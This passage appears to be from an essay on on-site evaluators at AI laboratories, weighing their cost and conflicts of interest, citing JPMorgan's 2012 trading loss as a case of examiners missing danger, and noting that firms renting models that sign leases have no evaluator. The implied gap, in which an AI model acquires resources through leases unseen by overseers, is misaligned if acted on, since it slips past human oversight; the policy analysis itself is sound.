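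Evaluators would see the laboratory's trade secrets and perhaps security weaknesses, so the laboratory would have to vet them and protect whatever they copied. Its staff would also spend time answering their questions. If the laboratory pays the evaluators or can ask them to leave, they have a reason to soften their findings. A public body could pay them instead, but it would have to compete with laboratories for the same specialists.

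In 2012 traders at JPMorgan's London office lost about $6 billion, although the bank's main federal regulator had about 65 examiners on site. The examiners had access to a great deal of information but didn't recognise the danger in time. Evaluators who come to a laboratory to study dangerous capabilities might similarly never open the lease files. Their agreement with the laboratory should name purchasing records, and their team should include someone who can read a contract as well as someone who can test a model.

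Evaluators would also cover only the few companies that develop the most advanced models. A retailer, bank or manufacturer that rents one of those models, gives it a budget and lets it sign leases would have no evaluator on site.
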